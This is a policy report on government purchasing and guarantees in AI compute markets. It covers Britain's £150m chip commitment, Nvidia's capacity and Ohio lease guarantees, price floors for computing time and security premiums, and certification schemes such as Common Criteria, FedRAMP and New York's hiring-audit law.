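The UK government sets a technical specification in advance and commits to buying hardware that meets it. The hardware must outperform the best currently available, according to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The government then installs it in the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that British researchers, small firms and public bodies use free of charge. Besides earning revenue, the supplier can show other customers how its chips perform on a wide range of real work.

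Suppliers carry the technical risk because they spend their own money developing a chip, and the government owes nothing if it is too slow. Once a chip passes, the government takes on the risk of low sales, but only up to £150m. The pneumococcal vaccine makers, by contrast, kept most of that risk even after their products had qualified.

The real subsidy is probably much smaller than £150m, because the government wants a supercomputer anyway and would otherwise spend the money on established chips. If the new chips do as much useful work as £120m of Nvidia hardware, the scheme costs taxpayers £30m. If they do as much as £180m of Nvidia hardware, taxpayers gain £30m. If researchers can't get their software to run on the new chips, taxpayers lose the whole £150m.

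### What counts as better

No single number measures how well a chip runs AI models. Suppose one chip gives each user 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and produces 20,000 a second across all its users, while another gives each user 100 a second and produces 60,000 in total. A researcher waiting for one long answer would prefer the first chip, and a laboratory processing a million documents would prefer the second. Each supplier has a reason to lobby for the measure that suits its design.

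Researchers in Edinburgh and London released a benchmark in September 2026 that tries to address this. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) calls it a "hardware suitability map" that replaces single-number rankings. ARIA, a British public research agency, funded it, but the government does not appear to have adopted it for its chip purchase.

The date of the comparison also matters. A firm that won a contract in summer 2026 would have its chips running about 18 months later, which is roughly the gap between generations of AI hardware. If the best chips on the market doubled in speed over that time, a new chip twice as fast as its rivals at signing would only match them when it went live. The government could instead require suppliers to beat whatever is on sale at delivery, but suppliers wouldn't know how fast those chips would be and would probably want a higher price. Keeping £250m for a later purchase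 reduces the problem, since by then the government will know more about which designs work.

The eligibility rules are unclear. In 2025 ministers talked about British start-ups. The June 2026 announcement said the £150m would buy chips from innovative start-ups and leading British chip designers. It also called British firms "well placed to compete", which suggests they could face foreign rivals. Raconteur pointed out that the plan did not require the sellers to be based in Britain. A month later, The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* still described the £150m as money for British companies.

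The American firms Groq and Cerebras, which also make inference chips, were already expanding in Britain when the government announced the scheme. If they can bid, taxpayers may get better chips, but the money may do nothing for British firms. If they can't, the government will have few suppliers and will find it harder to bargain over the price.

### The award planned for summer 2026

On 29 July 2026 DSIT still described the chip purchase as "upcoming", although it planned to make an award that summer. It doesn't appear to have made one since. The department also hadn't chosen a site for the chips. It gave potential hosts until 10 August to express interest, and the first phase alone could need 10 megawatts of power.

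The change of government may have caused some of the delay. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by July. Burnham's government kept the pledge but decided to abolish DSIT, The News International reported. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has taken over at least some of DSIT's spending, according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, kept his job.

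On 2 December the government announced the first two contracts under a separate £180m early-customer scheme, neither of which is for chips. One went to Arondite, which will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and the other to Doubleword, which aims to make the state's computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

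The government defines an advance market commitment as binding, but until a firm has a signed contract, it has to rely on a budget figure and ministers' promises. Narayan (2025), in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, also told a House of Lords committee that the original £100m was "subject to due diligence".

### Performance, not security

The commitment is to buy chips that perform well, and none of the conditions published so far requires them to resist hackers, protect the models running on them or let outsiders verify what their users are doing. The tender could still include such conditions, since DSIT wrote in its plan that government purchases can set expectations for security as well as performance.

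The published security standards apply to the host site. DSIT wants the site to hold two common certificates, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, or to have a credible plan to get them by December 2028, several months after the first chips should go live. DSIT will also consider whether a site can meet a tougher government standard that covers access control, security monitoring and staff training.

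The plan funds hardware security separately, through an £18m research programme. It also promotes CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against memory flaws into the processor. A government that wanted to support trusted compute could require a feature like this in the chips it commits to buy, much as the vaccine donors specified which strains a vaccine had to cover. Only suppliers that met the security requirement could then compete on speed. This would probably reduce the number of bidders and raise the price, but it would give firms a customer for security that private buyers may not want to pay for.

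### Did Fractile and Olix need a public customer?

Fractile and Olix, the two best-known candidates for the money, have raised large sums since the government made its promise. The figures for Fractile come from two City AM articles, *Fractile pledges £100m UK expansion amid AI chip push* and *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*, and from the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Those for Olix come from the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026).

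| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Government promises up to £100m |
| February 2026 | Fractile, which has raised about £25.5m to date, announces a £100m expansion in Britain |
| Early 2026 | Olix raises $220m |
| May 2026 | Fractile raises £165m |
| June 2026 | Government raises its commitment to £150m |
| July 2026 | Olix announces a nine-figure round that includes a state investment fund |
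| November 2026 | Fractile raises over £500m, including money from two state investors, at a valuation above £5bn |

Investors provided most of this money after the promise, but they had other reasons to do so. City AM attributed the interest in Fractile and similar firms to demand for alternatives to Nvidia, whose customers were worried about supply, energy use and cost. *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure* (Nugent, 2026) reported that venture capitalists had been putting money into AI chips for several years. Computer Weekly's *Fractile expansion demonstrates UK growth opportunity* reported that in February Fractile was already aiming to have its chips ready in 2026, so it must have done much of the design work before the government offered to buy anything.

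The promise is also small compared with these sums. Suppose investors thought Fractile had an even chance of winning half of the £150m and would make a 40% profit on the sale. The promise would then be worth 0.5 × £75m × 0.4 = £15m to the company, or 0.3% of a £5bn valuation. That might pay for some extra engineering, but it can't explain a £500m funding round.

The commitment could have mattered more at the start. The original £100m was about four times everything Fractile had raised by February 2026, and a young company may find investors more easily if it can point to a possible government order. Lumai, an Oxford firm whose processors compute with light, welcomed the promise as a "significant signal of intent" in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025), though Lumai could itself benefit from the scheme. But a firm only gets the money if its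 chips beat the best available. The companies most likely to manage this have already raised enough to hire large engineering teams, and they need the government's help least.

Demand for new chips may still have been inadequate. Customers clearly want AI chips, but a data centre may hesitate to rely on an unproven design from a new company. Each data centre would rather let another one try it first. ARIA argues that start-ups also struggle to demonstrate their products because large, closed systems dominate the market. A public buyer that publishes its results could help every later customer, which is a better case for public money than a general shortage of investment. Investors have been willing to back Fractile and Olix, which suggests that they expect other customers to come forward anyway.

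Better evidence would come from comparing these firms with similar ones that had no prospect of a British order. Suppose funding for British inference-chip start-ups rose fivefold in the year after the promise, while funding for their American counterparts rose fourfold. That would suggest the promise, or something else peculiar to Britain, accounted for about a fifth of the British total. But with so few firms, one large funding round like Fractile's could distort the result. The comparison would also be less reliable if American firms can bid, because the promise could have raised their funding too.

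Investors' forecasts might show whether they had counted on a government order, and board papers might show whether a firm hired staff or booked factory time because of it. An evaluator would need to collect these records before the award, because the winners will have an incentive to credit the scheme afterwards. The government did not mention a chip order when it announced its investments in Fractile and Olix. On the evidence so far, the promise to buy chips probably made little difference to how much these two companies raised.

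### What the government hopes to gain

The government justifies its purchase partly by the hope that firms will use their results in the public supercomputer to win orders from private data centres. Ministers have talked about British firms winning 5% of a world market that could reach $1tn a year in the early 2030s, which would be worth $50bn a year. The £150m purchase is about $200m at the exchange rate of Fractile's May funding round, or 0.4% of that target, so it will achieve its purpose only if other customers also buy from these firms.

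The other argument for the commitment is security of supply. In *Technology Sovereignty*, a parliamentary debate in March 2026, Narayan (2026) described three steps: get enough chips, buy from several suppliers so that Britain can bargain, and eventually make the most important products at home. A competitive British design would help with the second step but do less for the third, because the most advanced chip factories are concentrated in a few places overseas. Narayan accepts that Britain's manufacturing base is limited. A British-designed chip made abroad could still be unavailable in a crisis.

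*UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that ministers also want to stop chip companies from leaving for the United States. A single order is unlikely to keep a company in Britain if its largest customers and investors are American. The government could make the order conditional on keeping design work in Britain, but it would then have to decide what to do if the best chip came from a firm that refused.

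### Customer and shareholder

Sovereign AI, a £500m state venture fund, owns shares in Fractile and Olix. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, also owns shares in Fractile. If either company wins part of the £150m, the government will be buying from a firm it partly owns, and losing bidders may suspect that it favoured its own investment.

The financial conflict of interest is probably small. Sovereign AI has not disclosed how much it invested in Fractile, but it typically invests between £1m and £10m in a company, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. At a valuation of £5bn, £10m buys 0.2% of the shares. If a government order raised Fractile's value by £500m, that stake would gain £1m. The Pentagon has a much larger financial interest in MP Materials.

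The political conflict is harder to dismiss, because ministers have praised both companies in public and would be embarrassed if their chips failed the test. The government also deliberately links investment with purchasing. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* advertises "Government as your customer" as part of its offer to start-ups, and under the Hardware Plan the fund will help prepare new chips for use in the AI Research Resource.

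The vaccine donors let an independent committee decide which products qualified. Britain could do something similar by publishing the benchmark before firms bid and every bidder's scores afterwards. ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new hardware against commercial systems, has the right expertise, but it also works with Sovereign AI to develop the companies that would be bidding, so the government would need someone else to make the final decision.

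## Who bears the risk of unsold AI computing time

Britain's chip commitment covers the purchase of hardware, but whoever runs the chips still bears the risk that some computing time will go unsold. Nvidia has made far larger promises to cover that risk than any government has. It has agreed to buy computing time that some cloud companies can't sell, and has guaranteed up to $105bn in connection with leases in Ohio for OpenAI.

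### Buying what cloud companies can't sell

CoreWeave rents out computers built around Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 it disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3bn. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, provided CoreWeave meets conditions on delivery and service. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so losing that one customer could have left many machines idle.

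In 2026 Nvidia offered other cloud companies a similar arrangement. A quarterly filing by Nvidia describes agreements, typically lasting six years, in which the cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from it. The cloud company can take that capacity back whenever another customer will pay more, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the machines. These commitments came to $36bn in July 2026 and had fallen to $32bn by the next quarterly results, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

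Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Nvidia has agreed to pay a cloud company $2.00 an hour for 10m hours of computing time. If the market price is $2.40, the company sells the hours elsewhere for $24m. If the price falls to $1.50, it sells them to Nvidia for $20m instead of $15m, so the agreement gives it both a price floor and a guaranteed customer.

*Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia also takes a cut of rental revenue above the minimum it guarantees. The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials is similar in that the guarantor covers the losses and shares in the gains. But Nvidia also profits on the equipment, and it can use spare hours for its own research, which a public agency may not be able to do.

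### The Ohio guarantees

The Ohio promise protects the landlord, SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SB Energy is building a data-centre campus in Pike County and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders want a more creditworthy party to guarantee the rent.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250bn of OpenAI's data centre debt. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) says this figure covered the lease and construction debt but not the chips. Nvidia was also considering a separate deal to finance $350bn of chip purchases, and its shares fell 4.5% in a morning (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026). A fund manager quoted by Gerut said the yearly cost of insuring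 $10m of Nvidia's bonds rose from $40,000 to $82,000.

By 14 August the planned guarantee was below $120bn, and three days later the companies signed at $105bn, Fortune (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that Nvidia had planned to cover the whole campus. The signed deal covers 4.25 of its 8 gigawatts of computing load, with an option on the rest (Nvidia (2026)). At the original rate, guaranteeing 4.25 gigawatts would have come to about $133bn. Roughly $117bn of the reduction came from covering less of the site, and the other $28bn from guaranteeing less per gigawatt.

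Each of the nine buildings has its own guarantee, which takes effect only when the building is ready and its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to start in its 2029 financial year, which begins in January 2028. Nvidia's exposure then rises as more buildings open and falls as OpenAI pays its rent. A guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) uses SB Energy's filings to trace what happens if OpenAI defaults. The landlord must notify both OpenAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's affiliate gets time to pay. Nvidia may then pay to keep the lease alive, but it doesn't have to. If the default stands, Nvidia can take on the lease, ask SB Energy to find another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. Nvidia generally owes the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers by reletting or selling, according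 to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026).

For example, if the guaranteed minimum for one building were $10bn and SB Energy could recover only $7bn, Nvidia would owe $3bn. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but that agreement may be worth very little if OpenAI is insolvent.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* lists "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on residual value among the terms of its Ohio guarantee. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, slightly oversimplifies by describing the guarantee as backing the value of the property instead of the tenant's rent. The guarantee takes effect if OpenAI defaults, and the amount Nvidia pays then depends largely on the value of the buildings.

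| | CoreWeave order (2025) | Cloud agreements (2026) | Ohio guarantees (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes Nvidia pay | CoreWeave has unsold capacity | No one else offers the cloud company a better rate | OpenAI defaults and the landlord can't recover the guaranteed value |
| What Nvidia receives | Computing time | Computing time, and sometimes a share of revenue | A claim on OpenAI, and the option to take on the lease |
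| Size | $6.3bn initially | $32bn | Up to $105bn |
| Length | Until April 2032 | Typically six years | Up to 20 years per lease |

A fall in the price of computing time would by itself cost Nvidia money under the cloud agreements. Under the Ohio guarantees, the price could halve without costing Nvidia anything, as long as OpenAI kept paying its rent. If OpenAI defaulted during a boom, SB Energy would easily find another tenant. Nvidia loses heavily only if OpenAI fails and nobody else wants the site. Those two events are likely to happen together, and a slump that caused both would also hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

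### What Nvidia gets in return

The campus must use Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150bn to $200bn of revenue. At its recent gross margin of 75%, its gross profit would be $112bn to $150bn per generation, more than the whole guarantee.

Some of those sales would have happened anyway. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2026 that supply was holding back the company's growth, so Nvidia could have sold many of the same chips to other customers. Nvidia responds that sites with enough power are also scarce, and that this one can house several generations of its chips. Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia is supporting the customers who buy its products. Nvidia denies that the deal is circular, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease.

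By November 2026, Nvidia's exposure under guarantees of all kinds had reached $118bn, and the company had paid nothing under them (ABC Color, *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías*, 2026). The lack of payments is only weak evidence that the guarantees are cheap, because none of the Ohio guarantees had taken effect.

A guarantee can also be worth a lot to a borrower even if it never pays out. SB Energy's chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said that Nvidia's involvement helps secure investment-grade financing, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*. In a hypothetical case, a guarantee that cut the interest rate on $50bn of debt from 8% to 6% would save the borrower $1bn a year. A government that gave the same guarantee for free would be providing a subsidy of roughly that much, even if its accounts showed no spending.

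The terms of a guarantee also determine whom it protects. Perera points out that SB Energy can sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. The new owner and its lender would then be left with an empty data centre while the previous owner collected the money. A public guarantee would need to specify what happens to it if the building is sold.

### The argument over a federal backstop

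OpenAI had publicly discussed government support before it turned to Nvidia. On 5 November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She used the word "backstop" and said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing. Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

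David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had really asked for a bailout, but that the government wanted to make permits and power generation easier.

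Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. He also suggested that governments might build and own computing capacity and keep the profits.

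OpenAI was still interested in other kinds of public money. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, it had asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. A tax credit lowers the cost of building a data centre, but the owner still bears the risk of unsold computing time.

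Sacks's argument works well for general AI computing. If one developer fails while others are growing, the others can rent its data centres, and the lenders who misjudged it can take the loss. Nine months later a private company agreed to bear much of the risk in Ohio because it expected to profit. The argument is weaker for secure capacity that only a few vetted users need, since a rival developer might have no reason to keep paying for the security.

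The federal government helped with the Ohio campus without offering a guarantee. The campus is partly on Energy Department land, and the commerce and energy secretaries were closely involved, according to Hindustan Times.

### Governments as customers

Public bodies also buy computing time, usually for researchers. This gives cloud companies some revenue, but the public bodies don't promise to buy whatever computing time goes unsold.

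Britain's plan is the most specific. In February 2026, DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) set out a contract, worth an estimated £250m including VAT, to add cloud computing to the AI Research Resource. It would run from June 2026 to March 2029, with a possible one-year extension, and serve the same kinds of users as the supercomputers. One contractor would manage the service and buy time from several cloud companies. The notice was an early approach to suppliers, so the final terms may differ. DSIT said suppliers could start looking for cloud partners "at their own risk".

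Without VAT, the contract is worth about £214m, or $286m at £1 to $1.33. At $2.40 an hour per chip, that would keep fewer than 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running until March 2029, even if the contractor charged nothing for its own work. That would help British researchers but do little to steady the market.

The European Union is planning on a larger scale. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20bn fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Under rules the Commission proposed that July, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, the participating countries would pay at least as much, and private partners would cover the rest. In return, researchers, start-ups and public bodies would get some of the computing time.

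If public funders paid 34% of the cost and took 34% of the hours, the private partners would still have to find customers for the other 66%. The proposal does not appear to commit any government to buying unsold hours. It therefore reduces what investors can lose on construction but leaves them with most of the risk that hours go unsold. A firm promise from public bodies to rent a further 20% of the hours would do more to help secure a bank loan, but taxpayers would pay for those hours whether or not anyone used them.

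The American scheme relies heavily on donations. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with other federal agencies and private companies contributing computing time, data and models. Nvidia pledged $30m of support and Microsoft $20m in cloud credits. American researchers and teachers apply for free access. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6bn over six years, but Congress had not provided that money when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. MeriTalk reported that the plan called for more partnerships with technology companies and a "lean" operation to run the resource.

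Donated computing time is a poor basis for a guarantee, because companies have the most to spare when demand is weak and may withdraw it when demand is strong. A safety researcher who needs a large cluster during a boom would then have trouble getting one.

### Power and permits in return for security

None of these schemes pays specifically for protection against hackers. IFP proposes that the government offer AI companies permits and power in exchange for security, because it thinks faster access to energy is the most valuable thing the government can offer them.

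It proposes "Special Compute Zones", where companies could build clusters of at least five gigawatts. The zones could be on federal land, near existing nuclear plants or at the sites of coal plants due to close. The government would speed up environmental reviews and use emergency industrial powers to ease shortages of equipment such as gas turbines.

Cheaper electricity alone would be a weak incentive. IFP puts the capital cost of an H100 data centre at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity at 5% of that. Halving the electricity bill would save about three cents per chip an hour, far less than the hypothetical 60-cent premium used earlier for a secure hour.

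Opening sooner is worth much more. A cluster of 100,000 chips that rents for $2.40 per chip an hour earns about $526m in three months. A 60-cent premium on those chips costs the state about $526m a year, so opening three months early brings in as much revenue as a year of the premium. This overstates the benefit for a company that can use its chips elsewhere or delay buying them until the power is ready. But new transmission lines in the United States take ten years on average, so the time saved could be much longer than three months.

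The two kinds of payment also differ in how long they give a company a reason to maintain security. Once a company has its permits and power, it has less to lose by neglecting security, and a threat to shut down a running power station isn't very believable. But a government can stop paying an hourly premium as soon as a site fails an inspection. However, a premium on rented hours gives no incentive to a developer that trains its models in its own data centre, unless the government also pays for hours the developer uses itself.

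A premium would be wasted on a company that didn't know what to build. IFP says that private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the most capable attackers and need help from American intelligence agencies. A sensible arrangement might use permits to get secure sites built, then a smaller hourly payment, tied to inspections, to keep them secure.

The Ohio project was a chance to try the first part of this. Nvidia listed jobs, at least $4.2bn of grid investment and an $80m community fund among the project's benefits, but mentioned no security commitments in its announcement.

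### Is a price floor workable?

A price floor for computing time needs a market price to compare it with. In July 2025, when the AI Action Plan called for spot and forward markets in computing, market sources told MeriTalk that no such market existed. CME Group announced its chip-rental futures ten months later.

Some cloud companies charged about $8 an hour to rent an H100 in 2023, when the chip was scarce, but many charged $2 to $3 by 2025, and the 2026 rate of $2.40 is in the same range. A government that had cautiously set a floor of $4, half the 2023 price, would have owed $1 to $2 on every hour two years later. Prices could also rise if higher memory costs make new chips more expensive.

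An index based on one chip gets less useful as customers move to newer ones. The floor would then need a conversion rate between chips, and small changes to that rate could greatly change what the state owes. Suppose a new chip rents for $6.00 an hour and the floor is $2.40 per H100-hour. If officials decide that the new chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, its price equals $2.40 per H100-hour and the state pays nothing. If they decide it does three times the work, its price equals $2.00 and the state owes 40 cents per H100-hour, or $1.20 for each hour on the new chip. Operators would therefore have reason to lobby for the higher figure.

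Nvidia's own commitments complicate the reference price further. At $2.40 an hour, $32bn would rent about 250,000 H100 chips for six years. Cloud companies with such agreements have less need to cut their prices in a slump, so the index might fall less. If Nvidia stopped offering these agreements, a government with its own price floor could owe much more.

How fast chips lose value matters just as much, because it determines the price an operator needs. Large cloud companies mostly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry, who has bet against Nvidia, argued in November 2025 that two or three years was more realistic. CoreWeave's chief executive replied that month that its A100 chips, a model from 2020, were fully booked. Both could be partly right, because a chip can stay busy and still earn much less than it did when new.

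The table shows the rent needed to cover the cost of the data centre and its electricity, calculated from IFP's figures. It leaves out staff costs and interest. The last column assumes that customers use 69% of the hours, the average in Zhu's study.

| Years of useful life | Rent needed if every hour sells | Rent needed if 69% of hours sell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.63 | $3.79 |
| 3 | $1.78 | $2.55 |
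| 4 | $1.35 | $1.93 |
| 6 | $0.92 | $1.30 |

These figures are somewhat too high for the shorter chip lives, because the building and its power connections outlast the chips. Even so, at $2.40 an hour, an operator that sells 69% of its hours needs its chips to hold their price for more than three years. A price floor high enough to protect an operator that expects two years of use would be very generous to one that gets six.

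A workable price floor would have to be short-term and fall each year. If rents fell by 20% a year from $2.40, they would be about 98 cents after four years. With a fixed floor, the state would then be paying more than half the price of time on old machines. A fixed floor would also encourage operators to keep those machines running when the electricity and space could go to better ones.

For secure computing, a flat payment per hour avoids most of these problems. The government can pay 60 cents for each hour that meets its security standard without using an index, and operators still have a reason to find customers and replace old chips. They would bear the fall in ordinary rents themselves, as they do now. If that risk kept them from building secure sites, the government could rent a fixed block of machines for the first two or three years. This would assure lenders of some income without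 tying the state to the price of a chip that may soon be out of date.

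## Certification markets with few buyers

A government that pays extra for secure computing needs someone to check that the computing is secure. Governments have created markets for such checks before without guaranteeing a price, either by refusing to buy uncertified products or by requiring audits by law. They have done so for computer security products, cloud services sold to American federal agencies, and hiring software in New York City. These markets have stayed small, though not all for the same reason.

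### The price of a Common Criteria certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. A company lists the security features it claims for its product, often following a template called a Protection Profile. An independent laboratory tests those claims, and a certification body issues the certificate. The company pays the laboratory, the certification body and, often, consultants who prepare the paperwork.

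*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that put the average cost of a Common Criteria evaluation at $250,000 and the usual duration at six months to a year. An older UT Austin lecture, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, gives $100,000 to $170,000 for a fairly basic evaluation and $300,000 to $750,000 for a more demanding one, which could take up to two years. It attributes the high prices partly to the small size of the market. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a laboratory director said two to four weeks could be enough for testing, at a time when the whole process often took 10 to 18 months.

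A company that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales needs $1.25m of extra sales to pay for a $250,000 certificate. The United States lists certified products for two years and other countries list them for five, so the company needs $625,000 of extra sales a year in the United States and $250,000 a year elsewhere. A large supplier of network equipment may be confident of making those sales, but one start-up told Sun and colleagues that it couldn't forecast what a certificate would earn.

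About 60 respondents to a survey by Sun and colleagues answered questions about obstacles to certification. Some 61% agreed that evaluation took too long for the product's lifespan, and 54% agreed that it cost too much for the benefits. A certificate covers one release of a product, and one respondent said that release was years old by the time the certificate arrived. Even so, 61% rejected the statement that certification added no benefit to their products. Sun and colleagues found many of their participants through Common Criteria conferences and user groups, so the industry as a whole is probably less enthusiastic about certification.

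Much of the demand for certification comes from governments. The United States requires certified products for some uses, and an equipment maker in the survey said it sought certificates so it could sell to governments around the world. But 37% of respondents strongly agreed that certification was not a key factor for commercial customers. Those customers may have good reason to be indifferent. A critic quoted in *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) pointed out that a certificate can't show that a product is free of security flaws. Japan has tried to interest private buyers by giving tax deductions to businesses that use certified products.

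### Purchasing rules and the Pentagon's suppliers

A purchasing rule can create a much larger market for audits if it applies to enough suppliers. The US Department of Defense used to let its suppliers vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors checked nine contractors and found that they weren't meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed to require outside assessments before it awarded contracts.

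Schoemaker (2024) reports in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that the US Department of Defense's original plan to require outside cybersecurity assessments would have applied to 221,286 suppliers. After companies and government agencies objected to the burden, the department cut the number to 78,085. It estimated that an outside assessment would cost a supplier about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. At that price, the smaller plan would still create a market for outside assessments worth about $2.9bn a year.

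A rule like this means the government doesn't have to set a price for audits. The department expected to spend only $10m a year on the programme itself, but taxpayers would probably pay much more, because suppliers can recover some of the cost of assessments by charging more for their products.

Auditors also risk having too few customers. An assessment firm that had hired staff for the original proposal would have lost 65% of its potential customers when the department narrowed it. A government that wanted auditors to invest early could promise to pay them for a minimum amount of work if it later narrowed the rule. The promise would cost nothing if the rule stayed in place, and it would cover a risk that the government controls.

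### FedRAMP's sponsors and its queue

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, has approved cloud services for American federal agencies since 2011. Under its traditional process, a cloud company must find an agency to sponsor it. The company hires an independent assessor to test its security, the agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and FedRAMP's staff do a final review. Other agencies can then reuse the work.

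Reuse saves money, but it gives each agency a reason to wait for another to go first. Suppose, hypothetically, that sponsoring a service costs an agency $200,000 in staff time, and that the service is worth $80,000 to each of five agencies. Sponsorship would be worthwhile for the five together, who would gain $400,000 in value, but whichever agency sponsored the service would spend more than it gained. A trade group quoted by FedRAMP (2025) said that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

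The assessor's fee was only part of the cost of approval. By late 2024, a company without a sponsor could expect to take two to three years to find one and get approved, if it found one at all. A separate route through a joint board had closed unexpectedly for nearly a year, stranding companies that had already spent money on it. The requirements also effectively forced companies to build special government versions of their products, which were more expensive and often worse than the commercial ones.

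The government reorganised the programme in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The figure for approvals in 2024 comes from FedScoop, and the others from FedRAMP.

| | Before the reforms | End of fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the year | 49 | 144 |
| Services in the backlog | Nearly 90 | None |
| Time for final approval | Over a year, sometimes nearly two | Under 30 days |

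Most of this increase did not come from new demand. By July 2025, FedRAMP had approved 114 services that year through the traditional process, according to the General Services Administration, which runs the programme (GSA, 2025). Companies had submitted only 69 new applications through that process by then (FedRAMP, 2025), so at least 45 of the approvals must have gone to companies that applied in earlier years.

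FedRAMP cleared the backlog by assigning nearly all its staff to it and by making the final review less demanding. Reviewers now checked that agencies had enough information to judge the risks, instead of trying to eliminate all risk as before. This division of labour seems sensible, but it means the number of approvals doesn't show how much security improved.

The reforms also included a pilot called 20x, which replaced much of the written documentation with automated checks and didn't require a sponsor. It attracted 27 applications and 11 assessment firms between May and September 2025, and produced 13 approvals. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the largest group of applicants sold software for managing risk and compliance, and could apply because the pilot didn't require a sponsor. Without sponsors to screen them, some applications were excellent and others were "terribly confusing".

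In 2026 FedRAMP proposed a temporary route that required no sponsor, for companies that had nearly completed the traditional process. They would have to submit a full assessment by 16 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. Knox Systems, which sells services in this market, reports in *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026) that new rules became optional in July 2026 and will be mandatory from January 2027. FedRAMP has described difficulty hiring qualified staff as its biggest risk, and more applications would add to the existing staff's workload.

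### New York's missing audits

New York City imposed a legal duty instead of a purchasing rule. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 60 of 200 male applicants and 42 of 200 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can keep using a tool regardless of the result.

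In autumn 2023, researchers asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for employers' audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports 18 published audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software alongside an interview. If one gives the software's score 55% of the weight and the other gives it 45%, only the first needs an audit. When the researchers contacted employers,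 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Auditors interviewed for a related study said some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private. Publishing a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue. Keeping poor results private may explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, even though auditors said many tools on the market scored below that level.

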